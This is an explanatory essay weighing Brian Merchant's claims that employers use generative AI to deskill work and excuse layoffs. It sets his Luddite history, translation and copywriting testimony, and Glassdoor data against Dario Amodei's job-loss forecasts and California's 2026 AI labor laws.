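# Brian Merchant's view that AI degrades work and serves as a pretext for layoffs

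## What does Brian Merchant claim about AI and work?

Brian Merchant is an American technology journalist who writes about artificial intelligence, labor and the power of technology companies. In recent years he has written mainly about generative AI, software such as ChatGPT or Claude that produces text, images, code or speech on request, and how employers use it. He argues that they use it mostly to make work cheaper, faster and easier to control, and to excuse job cuts they wanted anyway. Executives at AI companies have warned for years that the software could wipe out a large share of office jobs, but Merchant thinks they are describing the wrong problem.

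Merchant came to this view through the debate over Uber. He told Truthout that technology companies and their publicists used to dismiss critics of gig work as "Luddites", and that he began researching the original Luddites while working for VICE. He later founded Automaton, a project at the technology site Gizmodo that his AI Now Institute biography describes as an investigation into AI and work. In a 2019 essay there, he blamed management rather than robots for lost jobs. The Los Angeles Times hired him as its technology columnist in early 2023, and his history of the Luddites, *Blood in the Machine*, came out the same year.

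The newspaper laid him off in January 2024, after about a year, Talking Biz News reported. That round of layoffs cut more than 20 percent of the newsroom, according to the Wikipedia entry *Brian Merchant*. The AI Now Institute, which does policy research on AI, then made him its journalist in residence to study how AI companies plan to make money. Since February 2025 he has worked full time on a newsletter that shares its title with the book. In October 2026 its front page, *Blood in the Machine*, carried the motto "For everyone Silicon Valley is happening to" and listed over 45,000 subscribers.

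Merchant is openly partisan. Much of his evidence comes from "AI Killed My Job", a series in his newsletter for which hundreds of workers have sent him their stories. He admits that people who answer a call with that title are not a cross-section of the workforce.

### The wide frame

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the years after 1811. Their name is now an insult for anyone who fears technology, and Merchant argues in his book that this use misrepresents them. The historian Matthew Smith, in Origins' *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd*, also portrays them as skilled technologists who did not oppose progress itself.

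Cloth was Britain's largest industry after farming. Knitters and weavers worked at home or in small shops, set their own hours, and understood and often modified their machines. A good stocking maker used a stocking frame to knit the whole stocking in one piece. The wide frame, which came later, quickly produced broad pieces of cloth that somebody then cut and stitched together. These stockings tended to come apart at the seam, but the operator didn't need to know how to make a whole garment, so an owner could hire someone with less training, pay less and sell more. *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), a July 2026 podcast interview with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, is Merchant's fullest recent account of this history. In it, he insists that the wide frame was a fairly crude variation on a machine knitters already had, not a great technical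 advance.

The law was supposed to prevent this. Anyone entering the cloth trade had to serve a seven-year apprenticeship, and there were rules about quality, down to the stitching. Factory owners ignored both, arguing that times and machines had changed. Merchant again compares them to Uber, which maintained that it did not need taxi licenses because it was not a taxi company. Unions were illegal. The workers spent about a decade petitioning Parliament for a minimum wage, enforcement of the existing rules and a ban on paying people in goods instead of money. Some also proposed a tax on machine-made cloth to support the people it displaced. Parliament turned them down and then repealed the old regulations. Merchant told Truthout that many weavers saw their wages fall by half within 10 to 15 years.

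In 1811, with trade blocked and the harvest poor, workers took hammers to the machines that threatened their living and left the others alone. They usually sent the owner a letter first. The government made machine-breaking a capital crime and sent 35,000 soldiers to the north of England, according to *Can a New Generation of Luddites Take Down A.I.?*, The New Republic's review of Merchant's book. Merchant cites this episode whenever someone tells him that the better technology simply won. In Current Affairs' *Why You Should Be a Luddite*, he answers that the state decided the matter by force. The same interview mentions a device from the book that counted the threads in a piece of cloth. Workers favored it because it let them prove the quality of what they had made, but their employers did not want it.

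Merchant concludes that a machine can undercut workers without being better than they are, as long as it makes something people will buy at a lower price or gives an owner a plausible reason to pay less. Discussing automation over the past 200 years, he told Bateman that "it's not really a question of how powerful the technology is." He asks instead whether management can use it to justify layoffs, for example, or to flood a market with inferior goods until competitors go out of business. In Scientific American's *What the Luddites Can Teach Us about AI*, a 2023 interview, he argued that neither the textile machines nor generative AI were "quite there yet" when employers began to invoke them. Owners could still tell workers to accept lower wages because the machines would otherwise do the job.

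Poor output doesn't necessarily protect workers' jobs, either. A magazine review of the book, which Portside republished, notes that many people in the Luddites' day expected customers or the government to reject the bad stockings, but people got used to them. Merchant sees the same thing happening as companies ask the public to put up with software that is wrong one time in ten.

Merchant overstates the point, though, when he sets aside how capable the technology is. He told Bateman that illustrators often pay the rent with pictures for internal presentations and company magazines, where an image that is 60 or 70 percent as good will do. For work that the public sees, it may not. Managers decide what happens to the jobs AI can do, but which jobs those are depends on how capable it is. As the software improves, it can do more jobs, and the comparison with the wide frame, a machine that did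 inferior work, becomes weaker. An AI system that matches or beats the worker raises the same questions about who decides and who profits, but nobody can count on its work being worse or on people being needed to fix it.

### Two objections to the parallel

The New Republic's reviewer liked the book's history but distrusted how Merchant uses it. The reviewer argues that the Luddites lived when capitalism was only just arriving and communities still had older customs to defend, while workers today were born into wage labor and have no such customs to defend. The reviewer adds that Merchant's modern rebels, such as the taxi drivers who organized against Uber and the Amazon workers who won a union on Staten Island, did not break anything but ran union drives, which descend from the movements that came after the Luddites' defeat.

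Merchant would probably grant most of this. He credits the Luddites with helping to start the campaign that legalized unions, and when Bateman asked him what to do about AI, he recommended union contracts rather than breaking machines. He also defines Luddism loosely, as "questioning who machinery serves". The parallel then still holds as an account of how employers behave, but it looks much weaker as a forecast of how workers will behave. Merchant still partly uses it that way. When protesters in San Francisco disabled driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods, he called it a Luddite tactic.

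Bateman's own objection is stronger. He could imagine a world in which regulators had kept Uber out, but not one in which people still made cloth in cottages, because factories were so productive and gave consumers so much of what they wanted. Merchant answered that there was a "third road", in which workshops adopted the new machines under the workers' control and a tax spread the gains. He conceded that this might have meant less mass production. When Bateman asked for historical cases of a society taking that road, Merchant said that industrial history "kind of goes one way", before offering the unionized car factories of the mid-twentieth century as a partial exception. This is a major concession, because his argument depends on there having been a choice.

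### Four claims that need different evidence

Merchant tends to combine several claims, partly because the same employers appear in all of them. It helps to separate the claims because one can be true where another is not.

The oldest of Merchant's claims is that managers, not machines, decide to automate. This is close to a truism unless it also means that managers could have chosen otherwise, and that workers with more power would have got a different result. Firms that have no real choice would be evidence against this stronger claim. Jennifer Delton, in *What Now, Humanist?*, another review of the book, points out that many factory owners wanted to honor the old bargain with their workers but stood to lose the market to competitors who bought the machines. Merchant similarly says that once one big factory is running, everybody else has to compete with its prices. If unionized or worker-owned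 companies turn out to cut the same jobs at the same speed as everyone else, then it hardly matters who makes the decision. Merchant's best evidence for the claim is the contract of the PEN Guild, a journalists' union, which requires management to give notice and negotiate before it brings in AI that seriously affects the members' work. Merchant says that management broke the agreement and that the union had a formal way to fight back.

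Merchant also claims that AI makes much of the remaining work worse and lower paid for people who keep their jobs. In labor history, *deskilling* means reorganizing a job so that it needs less skill, which lets the employer pay less and replace the worker more easily. *Casualization* means turning steady employment into freelance, contract or piece work. Merchant told Charter, a publication about the workplace, that companies still need people to check what AI produces, edit it and "duct tape" it into existing systems, but bosses take the chance to label this work unskilled and lower the pay. His standard example is translators who now correct machine output. He also said that many companies that advertise themselves as "AI-first" are really replacing salaried staff with cheaper contractors.

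It would count against this claim if pay held steady or rose for the people who remain in AI-exposed occupations, where current AI can do or help with a large share of the tasks. It would also count against it if employers asked for more skill when filling those jobs. Merchant could easily be right that work gets "worse" but wrong that it gets "cheaper". For example, a programmer who spends the day reviewing generated code may enjoy the work less and earn just as much.

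Merchant also holds that managers use the existence of AI as leverage, a form of *labor discipline*, which means keeping workers compliant, for instance through surveillance, faster targets or the prospect of replacement. He paraphrased the message to Bateman as "we have the AI waiting at the gate", so workers should not push for a raise or a union. *Why office workers are turning against AI* (2026) argues that how people feel about AI at work depends on how much power they have there, since the tools give bosses new ways to watch staff and resist their demands. His claim could hold even if the AI does not work, as long as workers believe it might. It is the hardest of his claims to check, because a decision not to ask for a raise does not appear in payroll data, and the evidence has to come largely from surveys and testimony. It would count against his claim if workers in exposed jobs kept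 winning raises and organizing at the same rate as comparable workers elsewhere.

Finally, he says that companies often use AI as a pretext for layoffs. Blaming AI for layoffs made mainly for other reasons is commonly called *AI washing*, and Merchant likes to point out that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that companies do it. To refute him in a given case, one would have to show that AI now does the laid-off employees' work, and that the company has not quietly rehired, moved the work abroad or given it to contractors.

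This last claim is in some tension with the one about deskilling. AI has to do a real part of a translator's job to turn the translator into a corrector, but a layoff counts as AI washing only if AI was not the main reason for it. Both can happen, even in the same company. But the more convincingly Merchant shows that AI has taken over much of a particular job, the harder it becomes to argue that AI is only an excuse for the next layoffs in that job.

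### What he does not claim

Merchant accepts that generative AI has some uses. In July 2026 he told Bateman that there was little controversy over whether it can write code, at least routine code, though he doubted that the savings always cover the cost of checking the output and fixing its security holes. He uses Google Translate when he travels, and he does not object to such tools where they open a new market, since hardly any tourists would have hired an interpreter to order ramen.

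He also reports outright job losses. Many illustrators, translators and copywriters have told him that their work has dried up, and an article he wrote for Wired early in the boom described companies deciding that they needed far fewer concept artists. But he told Charter that the jobs most at risk "might not be immense in number", and he argues that bosses more often use automation to break up tasks, lower the skill required or gain leverage than to replace people outright. In *The real AI jobs apocalypse* (2026), from September, he wrote that AI is mostly making workers miserable rather than replacing tens of millions of them.

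Because he says "mostly", employment figures could disprove his claim even if every story his readers have sent him is true. The claim is also about the present. When asked about the future, he was much less sure than his headlines suggest. He told Bateman that in ten years AI could be a foundation of the average corporate office or peripheral to it, and that he did not know which.

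## How does he answer executives who predict mass job loss?

Merchant had worked out most of his answer by 2019, about three years before ChatGPT appeared. In a Gizmodo essay titled "'Robots' Are Not 'Coming for Your Job'—Management Is", he listed headlines from CNN, Wired, The New York Times and others about robots stealing jobs or coming for them. Gizmodo had run one too, and he admitted to having used the phrase himself. He objected that this phrasing hides the decision of a manager who compares costs, buys the robot and lets people go.

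Merchant wrote that when people say the robots are coming, they usually mean that a chief executive wants to cut the operating budget by 15 percent and has just heard a pitch for software that would supposedly do the work of thirty people in accounts payable. He thought the phrase made automation seem inevitable, so that nobody was to blame and people could only brace for it. He noted that the World Economic Forum, the World Bank and the IMF all use this language, and that they mostly recommend education and some help with retraining, which doesn't address the decision to automate. He also thought it led to bad automation, because managers who believe the robots are coming anyway don't ask whether a particular system works.

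Merchant conceded in the essay that managers "may feel as if they have no choice" because they answer to shareholders, boards and bosses of their own in an economy that rewards them for cutting labor. He also granted that the machine sometimes does the job better. He insisted that people still make these decisions, but he did not estimate how often managers have a real alternative.

### Amodei's forecast and Merchant's reply

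In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. He wanted AI companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" this.

Merchant replied in his newsletter on May 31, in a post called "The 'AI jobs apocalypse' is for the bosses". He first argued that Anthropic makes money when companies buy software that does office work, so a prediction that frightens junior analysts also advertises the product to their employer. In 2019 Merchant had begun his list of the real threats to people's jobs with the salesmen who pitch automation to executives, and he now treated Amodei as one of them. Axios also noted the awkwardness of Amodei giving the interview after a day on stage promoting what his models could do.

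Merchant then argued that the forecast gives executives a *permission structure*, his term for a story that makes job cuts look inevitable and so excuses the people who order them. An executive who lays off a department to save money has to defend that choice to the staff and the press. Once the head of a leading AI company has predicted that half of such jobs will disappear anyway, the same layoff looks like good planning, and rivals who keep the department seem slow to adapt.

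His last point was the one from 2019, that the forecast presents a choice as inevitable. Amodei had told Axios that nobody can step in front of the train and stop it, only steer it a few degrees. Yet the column describes people making choices. Its writers reported that every one of the scores of chief executives they had talked to was trying to work out when and how AI could displace workers at scale. They also disclosed that Axios asks its managers to explain why AI won't be doing a job before it approves a hire.

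Merchant is less careful with the numbers. In a later post, he gave Amodei's unemployment figure as "up to 20% of all jobs", which is a different and larger claim. About 4 percent of American workers were already unemployed, so a 20 percent rate would put roughly another 16 percent of the workforce out of work. People who lose one job and find another don't count as unemployed. Amodei also said "could", and his prediction that half of jobs might go applied only to entry-level office jobs. These distinctions don't make the forecast any sounder, and it was alarming enough as Amodei gave it, but Merchant accuses others of hype and should get the figure right.

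### Does it matter that Amodei has something to sell?

A forecast can serve the forecaster's interests and still be sincere, and even true. There is some evidence that Amodei means what he says. In the same interview, he proposed a tax on his own industry's revenue and noted that it was against his economic interest. Anthropic also let its head of economics, Peter McCrory, write in July 2026 that AI had not yet had a significant effect on the American labor market. It would be odd to publish that if the company needed everyone to expect mass job loss. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, sensibly described a later Amodei essay as a marketing message as much as a prophecy, but said that this did not make it insincere.

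Merchant's argument holds even if Amodei believes his own warning, though. Executives can use a sincere warning to excuse layoffs at least as well as a cynical one, and probably better. A forecast about what managers will do can also help bring itself about, because if enough executives believe their competitors are about to replace junior staff, some will stop hiring juniors first.

It is hard to tell how much Amodei's words changed. According to Axios, executives were already having these conversations in private and few wanted to admit it, so they hardly needed him for the idea. He may have made it easier to say in public, as the term "permission structure" implies, but Merchant has no direct evidence that any company cut jobs because of the forecast. Amodei defends the forecast by arguing that workers are slightly better off if somebody warns them. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote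 in June 2026 that he was not trying to be a "prophet of doom" and wanted policymakers and companies to have the best chance to adapt.

CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, made much the same argument against the language of inevitability within days of Merchant's post, writing that such talk hides decisions behind "a veneer of technological determinism".

### Can one company refuse?

Competition is the more serious difficulty for Merchant. In his July 2026 conversation with Bateman, he imagined a translation company that gets a tool that cuts its costs at the expense of its workers. He agreed that the company has "a pretty clear incentive" to use the tool, and said he did not have the answer to how to stop that. An agency that keeps all its translators on their old terms will lose customers to one that doesn't, just as the textile owners who wanted to honor the old bargain stood to lose theirs.

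Customers are part of the problem too. Bateman said he loves a grocery cooperative in his neighborhood that pays its staff a living wage, but he increasingly shops at a grim supermarket chain because the cooperative is so expensive. Merchant called this an extreme case and said that a world with less "cheap crap" in it sounded fine to him. Many people with less money would disagree.

Merchant does have one good reply. He told Bateman that the pressure to automate comes from a market that investors have distorted. Uber could go ten years without a profit while it squeezed out the taxis, and AI companies can likewise sell below cost for as long as their funding lasts. An employer who compares a translator's wage with the price of an AI subscription may therefore be relying on a price that won't last. In January 2026 Kahn described Anthropic and most other companies that only build models as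 hugely unprofitable. But if the software stays cheap after the subsidies end, the competitive pressure is real and the translation company still faces it.

How much freedom a company has also depends on customer demand. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that businesses often have a choice between "cost savings", doing the same with fewer people, and "innovation", doing more with the same people. This comes close to conceding Merchant's point. But suppose AI takes over 90 percent of the work in an office of ten, and all ten people spend their whole day on the remaining tenth. The office can now produce ten times as much. If customers want that much, all ten people keep their jobs. If customers want only three times as much, there is work for three people. A kind manager can share out that work or delay the cuts, but cannot create the demand.

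Managers therefore have a real choice at some firms, such as those with a protected market or fast-growing demand, but almost none at others. They have more choice when the same rule binds every competitor, so unions and lawmakers matter more to Merchant's argument than managers do, though his slogans are mostly about managers. A union contract at one company doesn't bind its competitors, and neither do one owner's scruples. Industry-wide contracts and laws avoid this problem, at least until the work moves abroad.

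Merchant's recommendations roughly follow this logic. He told Bateman that what matters is how much democratic control workers have over the technology, and he can imagine cooperatives, or factories with a smaller gap between the owner and the people on the floor. He joked that he ought to write a political manifesto explaining how to get there. For now he mainly wants more union contracts like the PEN Guild's. He asks very little of companies acting alone, which is reasonable if he thinks all their incentives work against giving workers more control.

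Bateman also raised the objection that if one country restrains how its employers use AI, companies elsewhere may outcompete them. Merchant replied that warnings about China are "90% plus specious" and that AI companies use them to get lighter regulation or win contracts. When Bateman pressed him on the other 10 percent, he turned to surveillance and the American military's use of AI. These are serious subjects, but they do not answer the question about industrial competition, since a translation agency in Ohio can lose its business to one in Manila regardless of what the Pentagon does.

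### The California bills

California lawmakers have since tried part of what Merchant wants. On September 4, 2026, he wrote that workers' anger over AI could be "channeled into productive solutions", and pointed to union-backed bills waiting for Governor Gavin Newsom's signature. Newsom acted on the last of them on September 30. Unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for, and the governor vetoed two that would have protected health care workers, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026).

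The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored several of the bills, listed the ones the governor signed. SB 947 bars employers from using AI to discipline or fire someone without human oversight and corroborating data. AB 1883 bans surveillance tools that infer workers' emotions or collect their neural data, and AB 1331 bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms. SB 951 requires employers to give workers more information about layoffs that AI causes, and requires the state's employment department to study how AI affects hiring.

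Most of these laws govern how a boss may use AI on workers, and only a few narrow ones restrict replacing workers with it. California State University may not replace its faculty with AI (SB 928), public school employees must be human (AB 2148), and businesses must connect a customer to a human representative within 15 minutes of a request (AB 1609). In those cases the legislature took the decision away from managers. The customer service rule also addresses the competition problem, because a company that keeps its call center staffed no longer has to worry about a rival that answers every call with software.

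The way unions won also fits Merchant's view that power matters more than technology. Newsom had vetoed several union-backed AI bills the year before, including an earlier version of SB 947. This time, Johnson reports, labor leaders told Newsom that the bills would affect their support for any presidential run. This doesn't prove Merchant right, since the public had also soured on AI in the meantime. Newsom himself blamed Washington, saying in ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) that the state has "to do a lot more in the absence of federal leadership".

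### Amodei's remedies

Merchant complained in May 2025 that Amodei predicted a catastrophe and then offered only preparation and a small tax. This was a little unfair even then. The Axios column also discussed retraining, briefings for lawmakers and broader taxes on AI companies and people like Amodei, though some of these ideas came from other people its writers had spoken to. But the tax was small. Amodei suggested perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from each use of a model might go to the government. Axios said this could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as he expected. Raising even $1 trillion in a year would require over $33 trillion in AI company revenue, roughly the annual output of the American economy.

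By 2026 the complaint was out of date. Kahn reports that in the January essay Amodei called for progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies' profits, and warned billionaires that if they did not support a good version they would get a bad one "designed by a mob". He said Anthropic's founders had pledged 80 percent of their wealth to philanthropy. He also wanted employers to find new roles for people whose jobs AI disrupts, and suggested that rich companies might one day keep paying employees who no longer produce anything of economic value.

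In June, Anthropic's CEO went further. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) describes his plan for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor. Taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains would pay for it, and employers would get incentives to keep their staff.

These remedies are much bigger than the ones Merchant attacked, and some, such as the incentives to keep staff, would apply before anyone loses a job. But they still do not give workers a say in how their employers use AI. Amodei told Axios that democracy depends on ordinary people having leverage because they create economic value, and that he worried about what would happen if they lost it. A basic income would pay their rent but not restore that leverage, since people who live on a government payment have no work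 to withhold. Merchant's preferred tools, unions and contracts, are at least meant to give workers leverage, but a union can't bargain for much if nobody needs its members' work. If Amodei's forecast comes true, his remedies will be more useful than Merchant's.

Amodei's promise to influence his own customers is more modest. In the January essay he wrote that there "may be some room to steer companies towards innovation" and away from cutting staff, which might gain some time. But he also wrote that any competitive AI company will have to serve both kinds of customer. Amodei, who sells the software, is citing competition just as the managers in Merchant's 2019 essay do.

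### The forecasts change

Amodei repeated his prediction in January 2026, in the essay and on stage at Davos. He again gave a window of one to five years, which moved the final deadline from May 2030 to January 2031.

In May, Dario Amodei sounded different when he appeared beside Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, at an Anthropic briefing on financial services. He brought up the Jevons paradox, named after William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. If legal advice becomes ten times cheaper to produce, people may likewise buy so much more of it that lawyers stay busy. Amodei said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, the other 10 percent expands to fill people's time. But he added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and might strain the economy in unexpected ways. Lichtenberg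 (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, pointed out that this speed undercuts his reassurance, because new demand takes time to appear and workers take time to retrain.

Amodei abandoned the softer line in June, writing that significant and enduring job loss "may be an intrinsic property of the technology" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) was milder, stating that the company does not seek job displacement and cannot say how much of it is unavoidable. The word "intrinsic" places the cause of a layoff in the software, which is almost exactly what Merchant had objected to since 2019.

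OpenAI's Sam Altman retreated more plainly. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in 2026 that Altman told a conference in Australia he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse. Merchant usually names Altman and Amodei together as predicting one, but when Axios published Amodei's forecast in 2025, it quoted Altman as the optimist on the other side.

Lichtenberg offers two possible explanations for why Amodei changed his forecast: new evidence persuaded him, or talk of a bloodbath had become too politically damaging while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court and facing a difficult regulatory climate. Merchant's readers will probably favor the second. But if Amodei predicts disaster to sell software, it is strange that he dropped the prediction at an event about AI for banks, with a banker next to him. One could reply that he changed the pitch to suit the audience,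 but an explanation that fits both the frightening forecast and the reassuring one doesn't help us decide which to believe.

Amodei's record suggests a better criticism than Merchant's, one that is more limited and easier to defend. In early 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing up to 90 percent of software code within six to nine months. Kahn found that by January 2026 this was largely true inside Anthropic, but that the share at most other businesses was 20 to 40 percent and rising. Amodei was roughly right about what the software could do but wrong about how quickly other companies would use it. Forecasts based mainly on capability tend to leave out the budgets, habits and managers' decisions that affect the speed of adoption. This criticism is also less reassuring than Merchant's, because companies that are slow to adopt a tool may still adopt it.

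Merchant has long put more weight on what companies are doing than on what executives predict, and in an interview excerpted by the AI Now Institute he described "a wide gulf" between the two. In September, he answered three years of such forecasts by concluding that AI was mostly making workers miserable. His position on mass replacement was hard to dispute that summer. US unemployment had stood at 4.2 percent in June, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*. That figure did not refute Amodei's original forecast, which runs until May 2030 and concerns entry-level jobs. McCrory too saw hiring soften for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

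## Does AI make jobs worse, as he says?

In translation, much of what Merchant describes has already happened. An agency runs a text through an AI system and sends the draft to a freelance translator to correct, a job known as *post-editing*. The agency reasons that correcting a draft is quicker and easier than translating from scratch, so it treats the job as less skilled and lowers the rate. Merchant, speaking to Bateman, paraphrased the agency's thinking as "We don't really need a skilled translator to do this."

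A hypothetical translator earns $300 a day by translating 2,500 words at $0.12 a word. Her agency then switches to post-editing, in which she corrects AI translations for $0.05 a word. To keep earning $300, she has to correct 6,000 words a day, which in eight hours leaves her less than five seconds a word to read the original, read the draft and fix the mistakes. If she manages only 4,000 words, she earns $200, a third less than before for 60 percent more words. Because the old rate was 2.4 times the new one, she earns more in the same hours only if the AI makes her more than 2.4 times as fast.

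Some real cuts have been just as steep. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, said one big agency cut its offer from $5 per minute of video to $1.50 when it moved to post-editing, according to *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a 2026 Financial Times newsletter by Sarah O'Connor and John Burn-Murdoch. He would have to get through more than three times as much video to earn the same money. Another translator said agencies in her field had cut their per-word rates by about half.

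Careful translators probably can't work that much faster. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, told O'Connor that he has to check the original and the machine's version against each other, which he called "two or three times harder than pure translation work". If he is right, post-editing done properly takes at least as much skill as translating, and the agency has merely stopped paying for that skill. But O'Connor also reports that many experienced translators refuse the work and that less skilled people are replacing them. This is deskilling in the full sense, and it can last as long as customers tolerate the results, as they did with stockings from the wide frame.

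Translators' pay and working conditions began to decline before generative AI. An essay in Latin American Literature Today, *Are Translators Necessary* (2025), describes how agencies introduced translation memory, software that suggests wording from past translations. Translators found it convenient at first, but agencies then made it compulsory and paid less per word because the work supposedly went faster. Baumgarten and Bourgadel, in *Digitalisation, neo-Taylorism and translation*, place post-editing in the tradition of Frederick Taylor, the engineer who broke factory jobs into small, timed steps. The Financial Times found that American translators' pay began to fall relative to the national average around 2010, when Google Translate took off, and is now consistently below that average for the first time. This history supports Merchant's view of how managers use new tools, but it also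 means that generative AI caused only part of the decline.

In an interview that Merchant headlined "AI is an attack from above on wages", the cognitive scientist Hagen Blix goes further. He thinks of AI mainly as a tool for pushing wages down, and less as one for raising productivity. The invented translator shows how wages can fall without much gain in productivity. If the agency cuts her rate by more than half and she works only slightly faster, output hardly changes but the agency's costs fall. Blix's account fits subtitling well, but is less convincing where AI lets people produce much more, because an employer can then gain without cutting anyone's pay.

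Programming is such a case. Experienced developers now write little code by hand and spend more time on design and on coordinating people and AI agents, which O'Connor thinks has made their work more human in some ways. Burn-Murdoch's explanation for the contrast with translation is that AI took over the routine part of programming, typing out code, but the interesting part of translating, working out how to say something in another language. Merchant hears from programmers who disagree, and he told Bateman that many have lost interest in their work since they began supervising generated code instead of writing code they were proud of. Both accounts can be true of different programmers, but neither supports a general rule that AI makes work worse.

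O'Connor adds that some companies are now dropping the human editor because they are satisfied with the raw machine translation. Merchant's argument about degraded work assumes that somebody still has to check what the AI produces, but in translation, that checking job may only be a stage before human translators are replaced.

### The stories in "AI Killed My Job"

Merchant's own evidence is mostly testimony. In May 2025, after many readers responded to an article on AI and jobs, he posted a call on the social network Bluesky that began, "Did AI kill your job? If so, I want to hear about it." That summer he published the first collection, on tech workers, with 15 accounts chosen from the scores he had received. Collections on translators and artists followed in August and September, and one on copywriters in December.

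The copywriters' installment has 12 accounts. The programmer Simon Willison quotes one at length in *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry* (Willison, 2025). The copywriter had expected a full career and had been able to give other people jobs, but ended up "relegated to someone who edits AI". The copywriter calls this dehumanizing and is still struggling with a loss of self-worth. The subtitle translators went through the same change, which would have harmed people even if their pay had stayed the same, in a way that wage statistics don't measure.

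A former Adobe employee in the tech installment, however, knew of nobody whom the company had fired because AI replaced them. This account deserves more weight than its share of the collection suggests, because an appeal for people whose jobs AI had killed was unlikely to attract it, and Merchant printed it anyway. Still, it is only what one person knew about a large company, and it is better evidence about layoffs than about whether the work got worse.

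Testimony like this is good at showing how something happens. A translator can describe the order of events, from the new software to the new rate, and when people in unrelated trades describe the same order, they are unlikely to be making it up. But the accounts can't show how common the experience is, since a copywriter whose income rose had no reason to write in. Most of the contributors are anonymous, so readers can't check their stories against the employer's. Contributors also can't always know why they lost work, because a client who stops calling may have bought an AI subscription, cut the marketing budget or found someone cheaper.

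### What employees write on Glassdoor

Glassdoor, a website where people anonymously review their employers, has much more data. Reviewers list pros and cons separately, and in *Worklife Trends 2026* (2026), Glassdoor's economists counted an AI-related word under pros as a positive mention, one under cons as negative, and one under both as mixed. The share of positive mentions fell from 55 percent in 2025 to 43 percent in 2026, when 53 percent were negative. AI also came up more than three times as often in May 2026 as a year earlier.

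A fuller Glassdoor report by the economist Chris Martin followed in August. According to HCAMag's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative*, the report put the positive share in 2019 at 81 percent. Merchant and many news outlets used this figure, but it is a poor baseline. ChatGPT did not exist in 2019, so those reviewers were writing about different software, and far fewer of them mentioned AI. The 12-point drop in the last year is better evidence that employees think less of the tools they have now.

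Of the critical comments, 20 percent were about AI replacing workers, 14 percent about being made to use it, 13 percent about the company neglecting its main business for it, 10 percent about AI in surveillance or in messages to staff, and 8 percent about unrealistic expectations. Merchant is right to stress that most complaints are not about losing a job, but wrong to write that job loss is not even a plurality of them, since it is the largest category on the list. He doesn't discuss the 9 percent who complained that their employer was moving too slowly on AI.

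Merchant took the report as support for his view that attitudes to AI follow power at work. He thinks workers need enough power to decide when to use AI and to feel safe from replacement, surveillance or a worse job. Company leaders were the most positive group, with 67 percent of their mentions of AI favorable, according to Allwork.Space's *Workers Are Turning Against AI At Work, Especially Women* (2026). At the other end, 98 percent of insurance claims adjusters' mentions were negative.

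Merchant also argues that bosses are less accountable for AI's mistakes, since nobody fires them over an error in a generated memo, while their staff have to answer for everything they produce. The claims adjusters fit this argument. One of them, identified as Jackson in WIRED's *You Know Who Really Hates AI* (2026), had to reroute a large number of claims that the software had misclassified. When he unknowingly passed on errors from its summaries, claimants and their lawyers got angry at him. He soon left for another insurer. But adjusters also have a simpler reason to dislike AI, which is that employment in their occupation fell 21 percent in the year to May 2026, according to federal data cited by TechSpot.

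Software engineers and recruiters are harder for Merchant to explain, because both groups were mostly positive and few of them run companies. He mentions them in his post but doesn't say how they fit. Engineers often have some choice in how they use AI, which would count as power in his sense, but they also have reason to worry about being replaced. Recruiters mostly use AI on job applicants, who suffer if it makes a mistake, so his point about accountability might explain the recruiters' views. But if power can mean seniority, freedom to choose, job security or avoiding blame, one of these can explain almost any occupation's views after the fact, so Merchant would need to say in advance which one matters.

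Power also leaves a gap between men and women unexplained. Among Gen Z employees, the youngest group, 42 percent of men's mentions were positive, compared with 21 percent of women's, and differences in occupation and industry explained none of this gap. Young women may well have less say at work than young men in the same jobs, but the report doesn't measure that.

Keum and Wang (2026), two researchers at Columbia Business School, tested the idea of power more carefully in *Positional Technology*. They used more than 12 million American Glassdoor reviews, over 4 million of them from 2021 or later, and estimated each writer's seniority from the job title. Even among people in the same occupation at the same company in the same year, senior employees mentioned AI more often than junior ones. Senior employees also wrote about it more favorably, though that comparison was looser because so few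 reviews mention AI. Junior employees were more likely to bring it up in connection with their careers.

This is good evidence for Merchant's reading, since leaders working in different industries can't explain it. But it is a correlation, and Keum and Wang acknowledge that senior and junior people may do different tasks even within one occupation. They also found that only 0.91 percent of reviews mentioned AI in 2026. The other reviewers may have no strong feelings about AI or not use it.

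Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) offers a rival explanation. The AIDE Institute, which tracks how companies adopt AI, compared what leaders said about AI with what they had put into practice. At companies that had said more than they did, 27.5 percent of AI-related reviews were negative, compared with only 7.2 percent at companies that did more than they advertised. If this gap between talk and practice is the main cause of the discontent, employees mind broken promises more than their lack of power, and a competent boss could win them over without giving up any control. Merchant might answer that workers with more say would have stopped the bad projects sooner.

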